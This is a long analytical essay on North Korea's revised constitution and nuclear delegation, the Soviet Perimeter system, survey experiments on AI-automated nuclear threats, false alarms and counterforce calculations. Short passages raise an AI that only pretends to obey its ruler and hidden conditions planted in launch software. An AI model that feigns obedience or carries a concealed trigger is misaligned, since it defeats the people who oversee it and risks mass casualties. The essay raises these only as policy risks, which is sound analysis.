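In May 2026 South Korea's unification ministry gave reporters the text of the North's revised constitution, which the North hadn't released. Article 89, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), makes Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the commander of the armed forces and of the nuclear forces in particular. It also lets him "delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. It contains nothing about an attack, Kim's death or an automatic strike.

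Many press reports that month claimed otherwise. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* cited Article 89, which only concerns command and delegation. Fox News quoted the sentence about launching "automatically and immediately" as an updated provision, but it has been in Article 3 of the nuclear law since 2022. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributed the sentence to the right law but said Article 3 had been revised, though the wording it quotes differs from the 2022 text about as much as two translations of one sentence would. The experts who told NPR that the constitution now contained a plan for automatic retaliation also seem to have confused the constitution with the nuclear law.

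By contrast, *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026) correctly described the clause as a power to delegate. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reported that North Korea put the full constitution online in November and that the text confirmed the changes reported in May.

| | 2013 law | 2022 law | Article 89 of the 2026 constitution |
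|---|---|---|---|
| Kim commands the nuclear forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When North Korea may use them | If a hostile nuclear state attacks or invades | Five broad conditions | Not covered |
| Automatic strike | No | Yes, if an attack endangers the command system | No |
| Delegation | No | Not explicitly | Allowed, not required |

The Institute for the Study of War's commentary says that under the amendment the chairman "should" delegate, but the institute's own translation has "may". 38 North's *Quick Take* also treats delegation as optional. Kim may therefore never have delegated.

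Analysts disagree about how much the clause changes. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation. The *Quick Take* says it is highly probable that nothing has changed, because plans for passing on launch authority have probably existed for years and were written into the 2022 law. But 38 North's earlier article found nothing in that law to suggest that launch authority would go to a successor. The earlier reading fits the wording better, since the law mentions a plan made in advance and assistants but gives only Kim the power to decide.

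Khamenei's death may not have prompted the new clause. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told The News International that Iran was "the wake-up call", and North Korea's assembly met about three weeks after the killing. But according to the *Quick Take*, the text released in May probably combines amendments from several sessions between 2021 and 2026. The clause was missing from the 2023 constitution, so Kim could have added it at any session after that.

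Article 89 lets Kim announce that others might be able to launch without saying who they are or whether he has authorised them. This suits him because delegating launch authority in secret would deter nobody, while naming his delegates would identify potential rivals. The same revision removed the assembly's power to recall him from office, so he gave up no authority at home in exchange.

### From Kim's death to a launch

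Under North Korea's written rules, Kim alone commands the weapons, he may delegate their use, and an attack on the command system should trigger a prepared plan. How this would work if, for example, a missile killed Kim in peacetime without warning has to be inferred from defectors' accounts and South Korean research, some of it years old.

Someone would first have to realise that Kim had been killed. His guards and staff might have died with him, and officers elsewhere would know only that he had stopped answering. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research institute, points out in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that North Korea has few means of detecting an attack early. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested to Smith that a senior party official might confirm Kim's death and so release the weapons. No published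 North Korean text gives anyone that task.

If Kim were killed, someone else would need the authority to order a launch. If he had delegated it, the members of the command organisation would hold it, but they would have to be able to reach one another and not have died with him, as some of Khamenei's commanders did. If he had not, the officers would have only the prepared plan and would have to decide for themselves whether its conditions were met. Cheon cites a 2017 study by Lee Yun-gul that named two of Kim's sisters as his most likely successors, but this was speculation about a family whose members rarely speak to outsiders.

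The missiles might not be armed when Kim is killed. Lee Yun-gul's study also claims that a body under the ruling party's military committee keeps the warheads in peacetime. If Kim decided to arm the missiles, a special unit would collect the warheads, drive them to the missile bases and mount them. Cheon finds this reasonable for a ruler who doesn't want one general to control both the missiles and the warheads. But the unit could have an accident or be ambushed on the way, and Kim, who has to order the transfer, would be dead in this scenario.

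North Korea may have since shortened this process. According to Jun, the 2022 law requires the nuclear forces to be ready in any circumstances to launch when ordered. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, infers from the North's simulated strikes on South Korean ports and airbases that its forces have become good at checking orders and handling warheads in wartime. Kim is alive to give the order in these exercises, so they are weak evidence about what would happen without him.

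The order also has to reach the crews. Former officers who defected described an army that relied mostly on telephones, along with radio and couriers, and whose computerised command system stopped at corps headquarters. Cheon thinks buried fibre-optic cable probably links Kim to the missile and warhead bases, and that the launch order would include a code to activate the warhead. American and South Korean forces would try to cut or jam these links. A mobile launcher hidden in a remote valley is harder to destroy but also harder to contact, which the Institute for the Study of War sees as one reason Kim might consider delegating launch authority.

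Finally, the crews would have to fire. They would probably expect to die in the counterstrike, and Kim, who could have punished them for refusing, would be dead. During the Moscow coup of 1991, Soviet commanders reportedly agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. North Korean officers might also refuse, or they might fire because they believed the Americans were about to kill them anyway.

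Retaliation would take five steps: recognising the attack, finding the authority, arming the missiles, passing the order and firing. If an attacker thought each step had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33% of the time. At 50% each, they would all succeed about 3% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, and the steps aren't independent, since one raid could both kill the commanders and cut the cables. But even a 3% chance is more than enough to deter an attacker who thinks losing a city would be 100 times as bad as removing Kim would be good.

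If the attack came during a crisis, retaliation would need fewer steps. Kim could already have ordered his forces to mount the warheads, disperse the launchers and wait for further instructions, and he could have handed over the prepared order. An attacker relying on a broken chain of command therefore has a reason to strike in calm times. Israel and the United States did not quite do this with Iran, which they attacked after months of threats.

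### A machine or an order to people

The word "automatically" suggests a computer that launches missiles when it loses contact with Kim. Lee Sangkyu thinks the law points toward such a system, which he compares to Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership. He thinks it goes too far to read the text as delegating launch authority. He adds that an automatic system depends on North Korea's technology and is probably a long-term aim.

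Panda and 38 North read the law as an instruction for people to carry out. Panda told Smith that he expected the arrangement to rely on organisational steps for now. 38 North points to the command organisation, whose members are supposed to help Kim through the "whole course" from decision to execution. It concludes that the law probably means survivors would follow a prepared order to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets, without reconsidering it.

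The second reading is more likely for now. The defectors' accounts don't fit a fully computerised launch system, and no outside analyst has described a test of one. North Korea announced in 2014 that it had automated its missile launch systems, but that may refer only to how orders are sent. The law still provides for automatic retaliation in the usual sense, which is a launch that follows from set conditions without a new decision by the ruler. Several other people probably still have to make decisions of their own.

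This also explains some of the confusion over Article 89. Park Won-gon, a professor of North Korean studies in Seoul, told Kwon that the new framework could allow a nuclear response to proceed automatically if Kim couldn't make a decision. It could if Kim had already delegated authority to people committed to a prepared plan, but the constitution alone doesn't make a response automatic.

### Deterrent, bluff or accident

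In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda takes the law seriously as a warning that neither killing Kim nor cutting him off from his forces would spare the United States and South Korea from a nuclear strike. He thinks the warning becomes more serious as the arsenal grows, because destroying all of it gets harder every year.

38 North is more doubtful. The law may do little to discourage a decapitation strike if foreign governments suspect that the prepared order wouldn't be carried out under the stress of war. Kim would know this too, so in a crisis he might feel he had to use his weapons before he lost the ability to give the order, even though the law was meant to let him wait.

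The rule could also be a bluff. Kim gains from publishing it whether or not a working plan exists, so outsiders can infer little from its publication. Davenport notes that a symbolic parliament's law is unlikely to bind the leadership if circumstances change. Bluffing also carries little risk for Kim, because nobody can expose the bluff without killing him first. If an attacker can't tell whether the plan is real, the difference matters less to the attacker than it seems.

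Jun worries most about an unintended launch. He lists accident, miscalculation and miscommunication as dangers of the automatic clause, and expects North Korea's safety systems to be poor by any standard. He also points out that South Korea plans to strike first if a Northern launch looks imminent, so each side could mistake the other's precautions for an attack.

Losing contact with Kim is a bad signal to act on, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that in one tense month the link to him fails ten times for harmless reasons, such as power cuts, and the chance of a real decapitation strike is 1%. Officers who launched whenever the link failed would almost certainly start a war by mistake. Suppose instead that they wait for a second sign, such as a report of an explosion at his headquarters. If a false report comes with one in every thousand harmless failures, and a correct report comes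 with 90% of real attacks, the chance of a mistaken launch that month is about 1% and the chance of a correct one is 0.9%, so more than half of all launches would still be mistakes.

The officers could reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm by waiting longer or asking for more proof, but this would give the attacker more time to destroy the launchers. North Korea has not revealed how much proof it requires. In practice, the people in the chain protect against a false alarm, because any of them can hesitate, telephone again or send someone to look. Because retaliation depends on these people, an attacker may doubt that it would come.

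38 North describes the prepared launch order as suited to a single burst of retaliation, with little regard for what follows. Only a named successor could then negotiate an end to the war, and Kim has not publicly named one for this purpose.

A ruler who had replaced his officers with machines would have no deputies to fear, but also nobody to leave launch orders with. He would have to rely on a machine to determine that he was dead and launch the weapons, or accept that his nuclear protection would end when he died.

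## The Soviet Perimeter system and experiments on automated nuclear threats

In the 1970s, Soviet leaders feared that an American nuclear strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Soviet engineers responded with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system for sending launch orders after the leaders had died. It is the best-documented attempt at automatic retaliation.

Most of the evidence comes from people who designed or ran the system. Bruce Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) draws on interviews with Russian designers and operators, and American officials confirmed key details for him. The journalist David Hoffman gave a long account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) adds Soviet documents. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, helped Hoffman with some of his materials, and both rely heavily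 on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent researchers would be.

### How Perimeter worked

Together, these accounts describe five steps.

1. The leaders switch the system on. In peacetime, Soviet weapons physically couldn't carry out a launch order. If radars or satellites reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which connected the weapons to the command network and authorised a reserve command post to act if the leaders died.
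2. Sensors look for an attack. They measure shaking of the ground, air pressure, light and radiation to detect nuclear explosions, while other equipment checks whether the line to the General Staff, the top military command, is still working.
3. If there have been nuclear explosions and the line is dead, a small duty crew in a protected bunker can send the launch order.
4. The order goes by buried low-frequency antenna to a command rocket up to 600 miles away. This rocket carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead.
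5. The command rocket flies over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmits launch signals directly to the missiles, which fire without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but saw nothing unusual in them.

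Blair and Podvig differ on who switched Perimeter on. Blair writes that the General Staff did so in the 1984 exercise by sending part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Podvig writes that the preliminary command needed the political leadership's approval. He also thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly couldn't order a launch alone, and believes that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had to join the call.

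### How automatic it was

Specialists disagree about what the bunker crew's job was. Blair wrote in 1993 that the crew carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". For years other experts described Perimeter as a fully automatic doomsday machine, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

Later accounts gave the crew more responsibility. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog and a weak source, describes three or four officers in a buried concrete globe with a checklist. They had to confirm that the leaders had switched the system on, that communication lines to the leaders were dead, and that nuclear explosions had occurred. If so, the officers had the authority to launch. According to the post, Soviet planners also drew up a version without the officers but dropped it as too risky. Beudot,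 in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, also describes three duty officers but places them under the Ural Mountains instead of near Moscow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 report in *Wired* magazine, describes a single man with a launch button.

Some of the confusion over whether the trigger was automatic may come from the name "Dead Hand". Rijmenants (2010) relays a 1995 interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Soviet leadership on the defence industry, who said that the "Dead Hand" was only one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. People who described an automatic trigger and people who described an officer's decision may have meant different parts of the same system.

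Podvig's documents, the best evidence on the question, show that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed having the reserve post issue the order automatically, but that the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that someone would still have had to assess the situation. He also writes that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew had, so it is unclear whether an officer who thought the evidence was wrong could have refused to launch.

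Perimeter's present condition is even less certain. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still spending heavily on modernising the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. Podvig thinks that today's procedures may differ in some respects but probably follow the old design. The American research organisation RAND lists a false indication of attack from the "Dead Hand" as one of three ways a nuclear war could start by mistake.

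### Why a dead ruler's threat is hard to believe

A threat to retaliate for a ruler's death is doubtful, because revenge cannot help him once he is dead and his successors, like Kim's, would have their own reasons not to launch.

A commitment made in advance can solve this problem. The threat benefits the ruler while he is alive because it deters attacks on him. If he can ensure that a launch would follow his death whatever his successors wanted, an attacker can't rely on their caution. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare this with a game in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

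In the United States, several presidents dealt with the problem by giving generals and admirals the authority to launch in certain conditions. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet leadership rejected such delegation as alien to a top-down system, and built bunkers and the Dead Hand instead. A ruler who trusts no officer has even more reason to make the same choice.

However, the commitment deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Soviet officials considered a proposal for an automatic mode, which Moscow would have switched on in a dangerous period and announced to its adversary, presumably to discourage a decapitation strike. The leaders didn't adopt the proposal, so American planners in the 1980s had no official statement to take into account.

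WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the *Wired* report, in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, give a different reason for building the system. They say it was meant to stop their own leaders from launching too soon, a purpose that didn't require publicity. A leader who receives a doubtful warning may feel that he has to launch before he loses the chance, but he can wait if he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Both men were defending something they had worked on, but the argument is sound, and it applies to any ruler with a small arsenal and little warning time.

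An attacker doesn't have to be certain that the automatic system exists. Let a be the attacker's estimate of the chance that it exists and is switched on, s the chance that it would succeed in hitting him, and r the chance of retaliation if the decision is left to survivors. The overall chance of retaliation is then

p = a × s + (1 − a) × r.

Suppose the chance of retaliation is 5% without an automatic system (r) and 60% with one (s). If the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is on, his estimate of the chance of retaliation (p) rises from 5% to 10.5%. That would be just enough to deter an attacker who thought losing a city would be ten times as bad as removing the ruler would be good. If the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is on, p is 32.5%. A rumour of such a system could therefore give a ruler some protection even if he never built one.

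Russia has used Perimeter's reputation to make threats. In July 2025, during an online quarrel with President Trump, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev reminded him of the Dead Hand, as the system is known. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. Medvedev's remark attracted attention but didn't make Trump back down.

### Testing automated threats in surveys

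No government has publicly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested the commitment argument with survey experiments. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

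In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence had confirmed the order in both versions, and had also confirmed that the system was on in the automated version.

The first survey, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, did the same with about 1,060 people, but left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, to see whether the results depended on them. The third, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament. Because this group was small, each member read both versions, in random order.

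| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% in both |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would launch by accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

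In the first survey, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed attacking the Russian troops, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. In both groups, 42% to 47% of respondents still supported an attack. Many of these supporters may have thought Russia was bluffing, or felt bound by the promise to Estonia.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with it, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, an unprecedented threat might give them a better excuse for retreating. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, automation makes retreat easier to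 justify but doesn't make the threat more believable.

*Out of the Loop*, a draft of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), found that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, worked better than vague threats that didn't mention nuclear weapons. But members of the public who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous and wanted more military spending than those who read the vague one. An automated threat that worked in one crisis could therefore leave the ruler facing better-armed opponents in the next.

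These results come from people who read a few paragraphs and had nothing at stake. The experiments also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing foreigners that the system exists. The threat in the scenario was meant to protect a conquest. If a ruler instead threatens to retaliate for his own killing, people may find it natural that he would want revenge but doubt that anyone would carry it out. Automation might therefore add more to his threat than it did to Putin's, but nobody has tested this.

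In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They note that a state could bluff about having an automated system, since foreign governments would almost never see its source code. Spies or intercepted messages might help show whether the system exists, and a leader caught lying would be harder to believe the next time. They also expect the claim to be more convincing from an autocrat known to distrust his army. A ruler who had already dismissed his officers would fit that description better than any leader alive today.

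### The people an arsenal still needs

Perimeter removed the missile crews from the last step of a launch, but Soviet missiles still needed many people. The American military counts training, deployment, maintenance and supply among the functions of nuclear command, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). A ruler without officers would have to automate each of these tasks or keep some people to do them.

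| Task | What people do now | What could go wrong with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Protect warheads, launchers and bunkers from thieves, saboteurs and rebels | An intruder who controls the guards' software controls the site |
| Handling warheads | Take them from storage, move them and mount them on missiles | A handling fault could damage a weapon with nobody there to notice |
| Maintenance | Inspect missiles, replace parts, refill the tritium in some warheads | Faults that the machines can't recognise build up unseen |
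| Moving launchers | Drive them, hide them and choose new sites | Fixed routines make them easier to find |
| Watching for attack | Judge whether a radar or satellite signal is real | The system treats an error as an attack |
| Launching | Check the order against codes and turn the keys | A forged order meets no resistance |

Launching is the easiest task to automate because it is already nearly mechanical. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night in a missile bunker when the Pentagon ordered his crew to prepare to fire. They took the keys and codes from a safe, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited. Hundreds of hours in simulators had led them to expect the order to fire. His account suggests that a ruler gains less from replacing a well-drilled crew with machines than he might expect, at least when a living commander gives the order.

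Handling warheads and maintaining missiles are harder to automate, because the work varies and mistakes can be disastrous. In the Soviet Union, the 12th Main Directorate, a separate branch of the defence ministry, moved warheads from storage and mounted them on missiles. For early missiles, it did this only when ordered. People made serious mistakes too. In 1977 a crew loading a missile onto a submarine in Kamchatka damaged its fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its nuclear warhead landed in the water. The navy recovered the warhead undamaged.

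Robots good enough to replace an infantryman could probably do much of this work. But someone has to design the robots and decide what to do when a thirty-year-old missile develops an unforeseen fault. If the ruler kept twenty engineers for this, they could sabotage the arsenal or sell its secrets. They would have much less power than an army, since they couldn't launch anything, and the ruler could watch twenty people more closely than a million.

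### What the ruler would gain

A ruler who replaced everyone from the command bunker to the launcher with machines would no longer have to fear that someone would refuse to launch. An attacker might hope that North Korean officers would hold back after Kim's death, but this ruler would have no officers to hold back. In the earlier calculation with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, retaliation followed about 33% of the time. If machines raised the chance at each step to 95%, it would follow about 77% of the time.

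The ruler would also be safer from a coup, since nobody else would have the authority to launch. The Soviet design limited this danger even though it relied on people, because the bunker crew could not launch until the leaders had switched the system on and there was evidence of a nuclear attack. A machine that worked as the ruler intended would not try to replace him. But Forethought warns that an AI system might only pretend to obey, and this danger would be most serious in a system that controls the nuclear weapons.

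The ruler could also risk waiting in a crisis, for the reason Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave. Foreign governments would benefit too, because a frightened ruler with no colleagues to restrain him is one of the more likely causes of a nuclear war.

### False alarms with nobody to doubt them

Warning systems regularly produce false alarms, and people have usually caught them. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect several missiles launched from the United States, and a computer classified the signal as an attack. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's images didn't show a launch. He also reasoned that a real American attack would use far more missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread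 the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the danger was smaller than in the many accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, several higher command posts would have assessed it, and the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before retaliating. The worst likely outcome was a preliminary command, which wasn't an order to fire. But Blair believed that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account fits better with what is known of Soviet procedure, though nobody can be sure whether frightened leaders would have followed it.

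A less famous incident shows more clearly that a ruler who removed people would lose a safeguard against false orders. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. The staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order, which thirty identical machines would probably have obeyed.

People don't always catch such mistakes promptly. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs an incident in which screens at the American bomber command showed 2 incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The main warning centre, which received data from every sensor, detected no attack, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault came back three days later, while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and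 the crews started their engines again. The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into routine test messages.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little when people follow a checklist instead of their own judgement, and that the design of the whole system and the assumptions behind it matter more. This somewhat weakens the case against machines, since a carefully designed machine that waited for strong evidence could be safer than frightened people whose procedures assume that an attack may come at any minute.

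The Soviet Union feared a nuclear attack, and nuclear explosions are hard to mistake for anything else, so its system could wait for strong evidence. A small country's ruler has more to fear from conventional weapons. The missiles that killed Khamenei were conventional, and the raid that captured Maduro involved no large explosion. To cover these cases, a machine would have to launch on weaker signs, such as a lost connection, an explosion at headquarters or a missed check-in by the ruler. As with a lost link to Kim, false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks.

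Perimeter also stayed off until the leaders saw a crisis coming. Maduro, caught in a surprise raid, would have had no time to switch such a system on. A ruler who wanted protection from that kind of raid would have to leave his system running all the time, which would give it many more chances to make a mistake.

How reliable the automatic system would have to be depends on how much danger the ruler faces. If he has a 0.5% chance each year of being killed by a foreign attack, and the system halves it, his yearly risk falls by 0.25 percentage points. A mistaken launch at a stronger nuclear power would almost certainly kill him too, so the system makes him safer only if it launches by mistake less than once in 400 years. American warning computers produced two or three random false messages a year around 1980. At that rate, the system would make him safer only if fewer than about one in a thousand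 false messages caused a launch.

Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But nobody can measure such a small probability by testing, so a ruler whose engineers claimed to have achieved it would have to take their word for it.

### Software that errs or that someone deceives

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an AI system built to judge whether an attack is real, as Petrov had to, would have almost no data on nuclear war to learn from, and that its designers may not be able to explain its conclusions. A ruler might still want one because it could compare far more sources than one officer could, including satellite images, radio traffic and news reports. Shanahan, a retired American general, judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced language models were too unreliable and opaque for intelligence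 analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, but the shortage of data remains.

It is also hard to build a system that can question a false alarm but can't refuse to launch. Petrov disregarded his computer's warning because he considered what the Americans would plausibly do. A system that could reason this well about an enemy's intentions could also work out that launching after the ruler's death would achieve nothing except mass killing. The ruler would want it to question evidence of an attack without ever questioning its purpose. No one has shown how to guarantee that, and he couldn't test it realistically without convincing the system that he was dead.

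An enemy could fake signs of an attack to try to provoke a launch, perhaps at a third country it wanted to harm. An attacker would find it more useful to forge a signal that the ruler was alive and well, which would keep the missiles in their tunnels after his death. Soviet operators could fool even their own warning systems. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station demonstrated his equipment to a visiting party official by running training data on the live computer. The data showed a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached every higher command centre before an army command post cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

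A foreign intelligence service, possibly using AI to search for weaknesses, or one of the ruler's own programmers could tamper with the software. A programmer could add a hidden condition years before anyone used it. If every launcher ran the same software, they would all have the flaw.

Switching the system off raises a similar difficulty. If only the ruler can do so, a stroke or a failed sensor could start a war that nobody can prevent. If someone else can, that person can remove the ruler's protection, and foreign spies or domestic plotters could try to recruit them. The system might also retaliate against a foreign country if the ruler's own family killed him. Foreign governments that believed this would have a reason to warn him of plots, but also to destroy the system before it misfired.

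### What governments have promised about human control

The United States, Britain and France said in a 2022 working paper for the UN that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The paper didn't mention AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement isn't legally binding, and Shanahan notes that similar language appeared in the first draft of an American declaration on military AI but not in the final text. The general commanding American nuclear forces told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to humans.

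Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and North Korea's 2022 law orders an automatic strike in some circumstances. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) finds a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in a launch, but no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. He writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into nuclear command systems. A year earlier, Shanahan had seen no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into those systems. Kimball and Shanahan may define integration differently. Kimball proposes a formal commitment to human control, regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits.

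Schwartz and Horowitz favour a treaty banning automated launch, with sanctions against states that build such systems, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. They also suggest that states whose forces can survive a first attack would have less reason to automate, but this would not help a ruler with fifty warheads and few places to hide them.

None of these promises addresses a one-person regime. A ruler who launched nuclear weapons alone, through machines that couldn't refuse, would still satisfy a pledge to keep a human in control. Only a system built to launch after his death would break the pledge. For that system to deter anyone, he would have to let other governments know, or at least suspect, that he had broken it.

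## Finding, destroying and intercepting a small arsenal: calculations for North Korea

A ruler who automates his launch order still needs missiles that survive an attack and get past the enemy's defences. North Korea's arsenal is about as easy a target as a nuclear arsenal can be. Kim Jong Un has around 60 warheads, no working missile submarine, and a small, mountainous country with few good roads. To disarm him, an attacker would have to find the missiles, destroy them, and shoot down any that North Korea still launched. If the United States couldn't disarm Kim, it would have little hope of disarming Russia or China.

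### The case that small arsenals are becoming vulnerable

The best-known argument that such an attack is becoming feasible is in *The New Era of Counterforce*, by the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017). They argue that states have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), hiding them and having a lot of them, and that all three protections have weakened. More accurate weapons have made hardening much less useful, better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and cuts since the Cold War have shrunk arsenals.

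The part about accuracy is the firmest. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which is Lieber and Press's own summary, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. A standard formula gives an idea of what that takes:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

P is the chance that one warhead destroys the target, and R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy it. C, the measure of accuracy, is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. To raise P from 9% to 90%, R/C has to grow about fivefold, for example by making warheads land five times closer to the aim point. Achieving this with a bigger explosion instead would take a warhead more than a hundred times as powerful, because R grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power.

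Attackers can also now aim several warheads at one silo. This used to be risky because a near miss could destroy or deflect the warheads coming in behind it. Suppose North Korea had 20 hardened sites, the attacker knew where they all were, and each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target. If failures were independent, one warhead per site would give a 12% chance of destroying all 20. Two per site would give 82%, and three would give 98%.

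Accuracy also makes much smaller weapons usable. Heavy fallout comes mostly from explosions low enough for the fireball to suck up soil, and a small, accurate weapon can destroy a hardened target from above that height. Lieber and Press compared high-yield and low-yield strikes on hardened North Korean sites. Fallout from large ground-level explosions could kill millions of Koreans on both sides of the border. An accurate low-yield strike would produce almost no fallout and therefore kill far fewer people, as Lieber and Press also argued in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

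This could matter a good deal to a dictator who victimizes his own people. A foreign president who wouldn't kill a million of them to disarm him might consider killing a few thousand. Reviewing the 2017 article in *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) writes that low casualties make a first strike much more attractive, especially in a crisis.

But the comparison covers only sites the attacker has already found. North Korea also keeps many launchers in tunnels under mountains, where a small explosion in the air might not reach them. Conventional bombs might be enough to collapse the entrances and trap the launchers inside, but North Korea can dig more exits.

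### Finding launchers on the road

During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but analysts couldn't confirm afterwards that they had destroyed any. Lieber and Press think such a hunt would go better now, citing improved radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground, and faster ways of getting data to commanders. To support this, they mapped how well such sensors could cover North Korea's road network.

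Ludvik thinks readers could overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. He points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press admit that the North Korean results don't carry over to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. They also concede in their summary that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". In Inside Science, the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis doubted that anyone could combine so many kinds of data reliably and in time.

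Fetter and Sankaran (2024) give the most detailed criticism, in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They see little threat from ordinary camera satellites, because darkness and cloud leave the ground visible only about 30% of the time over land. Persistent tracking needs radar, which works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied how well radar satellites could watch North Korea. Its most capable option, with 21 satellites, could have imaged a given area 20% to 40% of the time, sharply enough to show objects a metre across, with an average wait of seven minutes for an image. Design, construction and 20 years of operation would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion. Watching an area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing roughly $1 billion.

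Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. Those of the Finnish company ICEYE weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that such a satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the ones in the 2007 study. Since it also costs a hundredth as much, the cost of scanning a square kilometre has hardly fallen. The main benefit of the lower price is that an attacker can buy more satellites, which shortens the gap between passes. This helps most against a small country, which has little ground to scan. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

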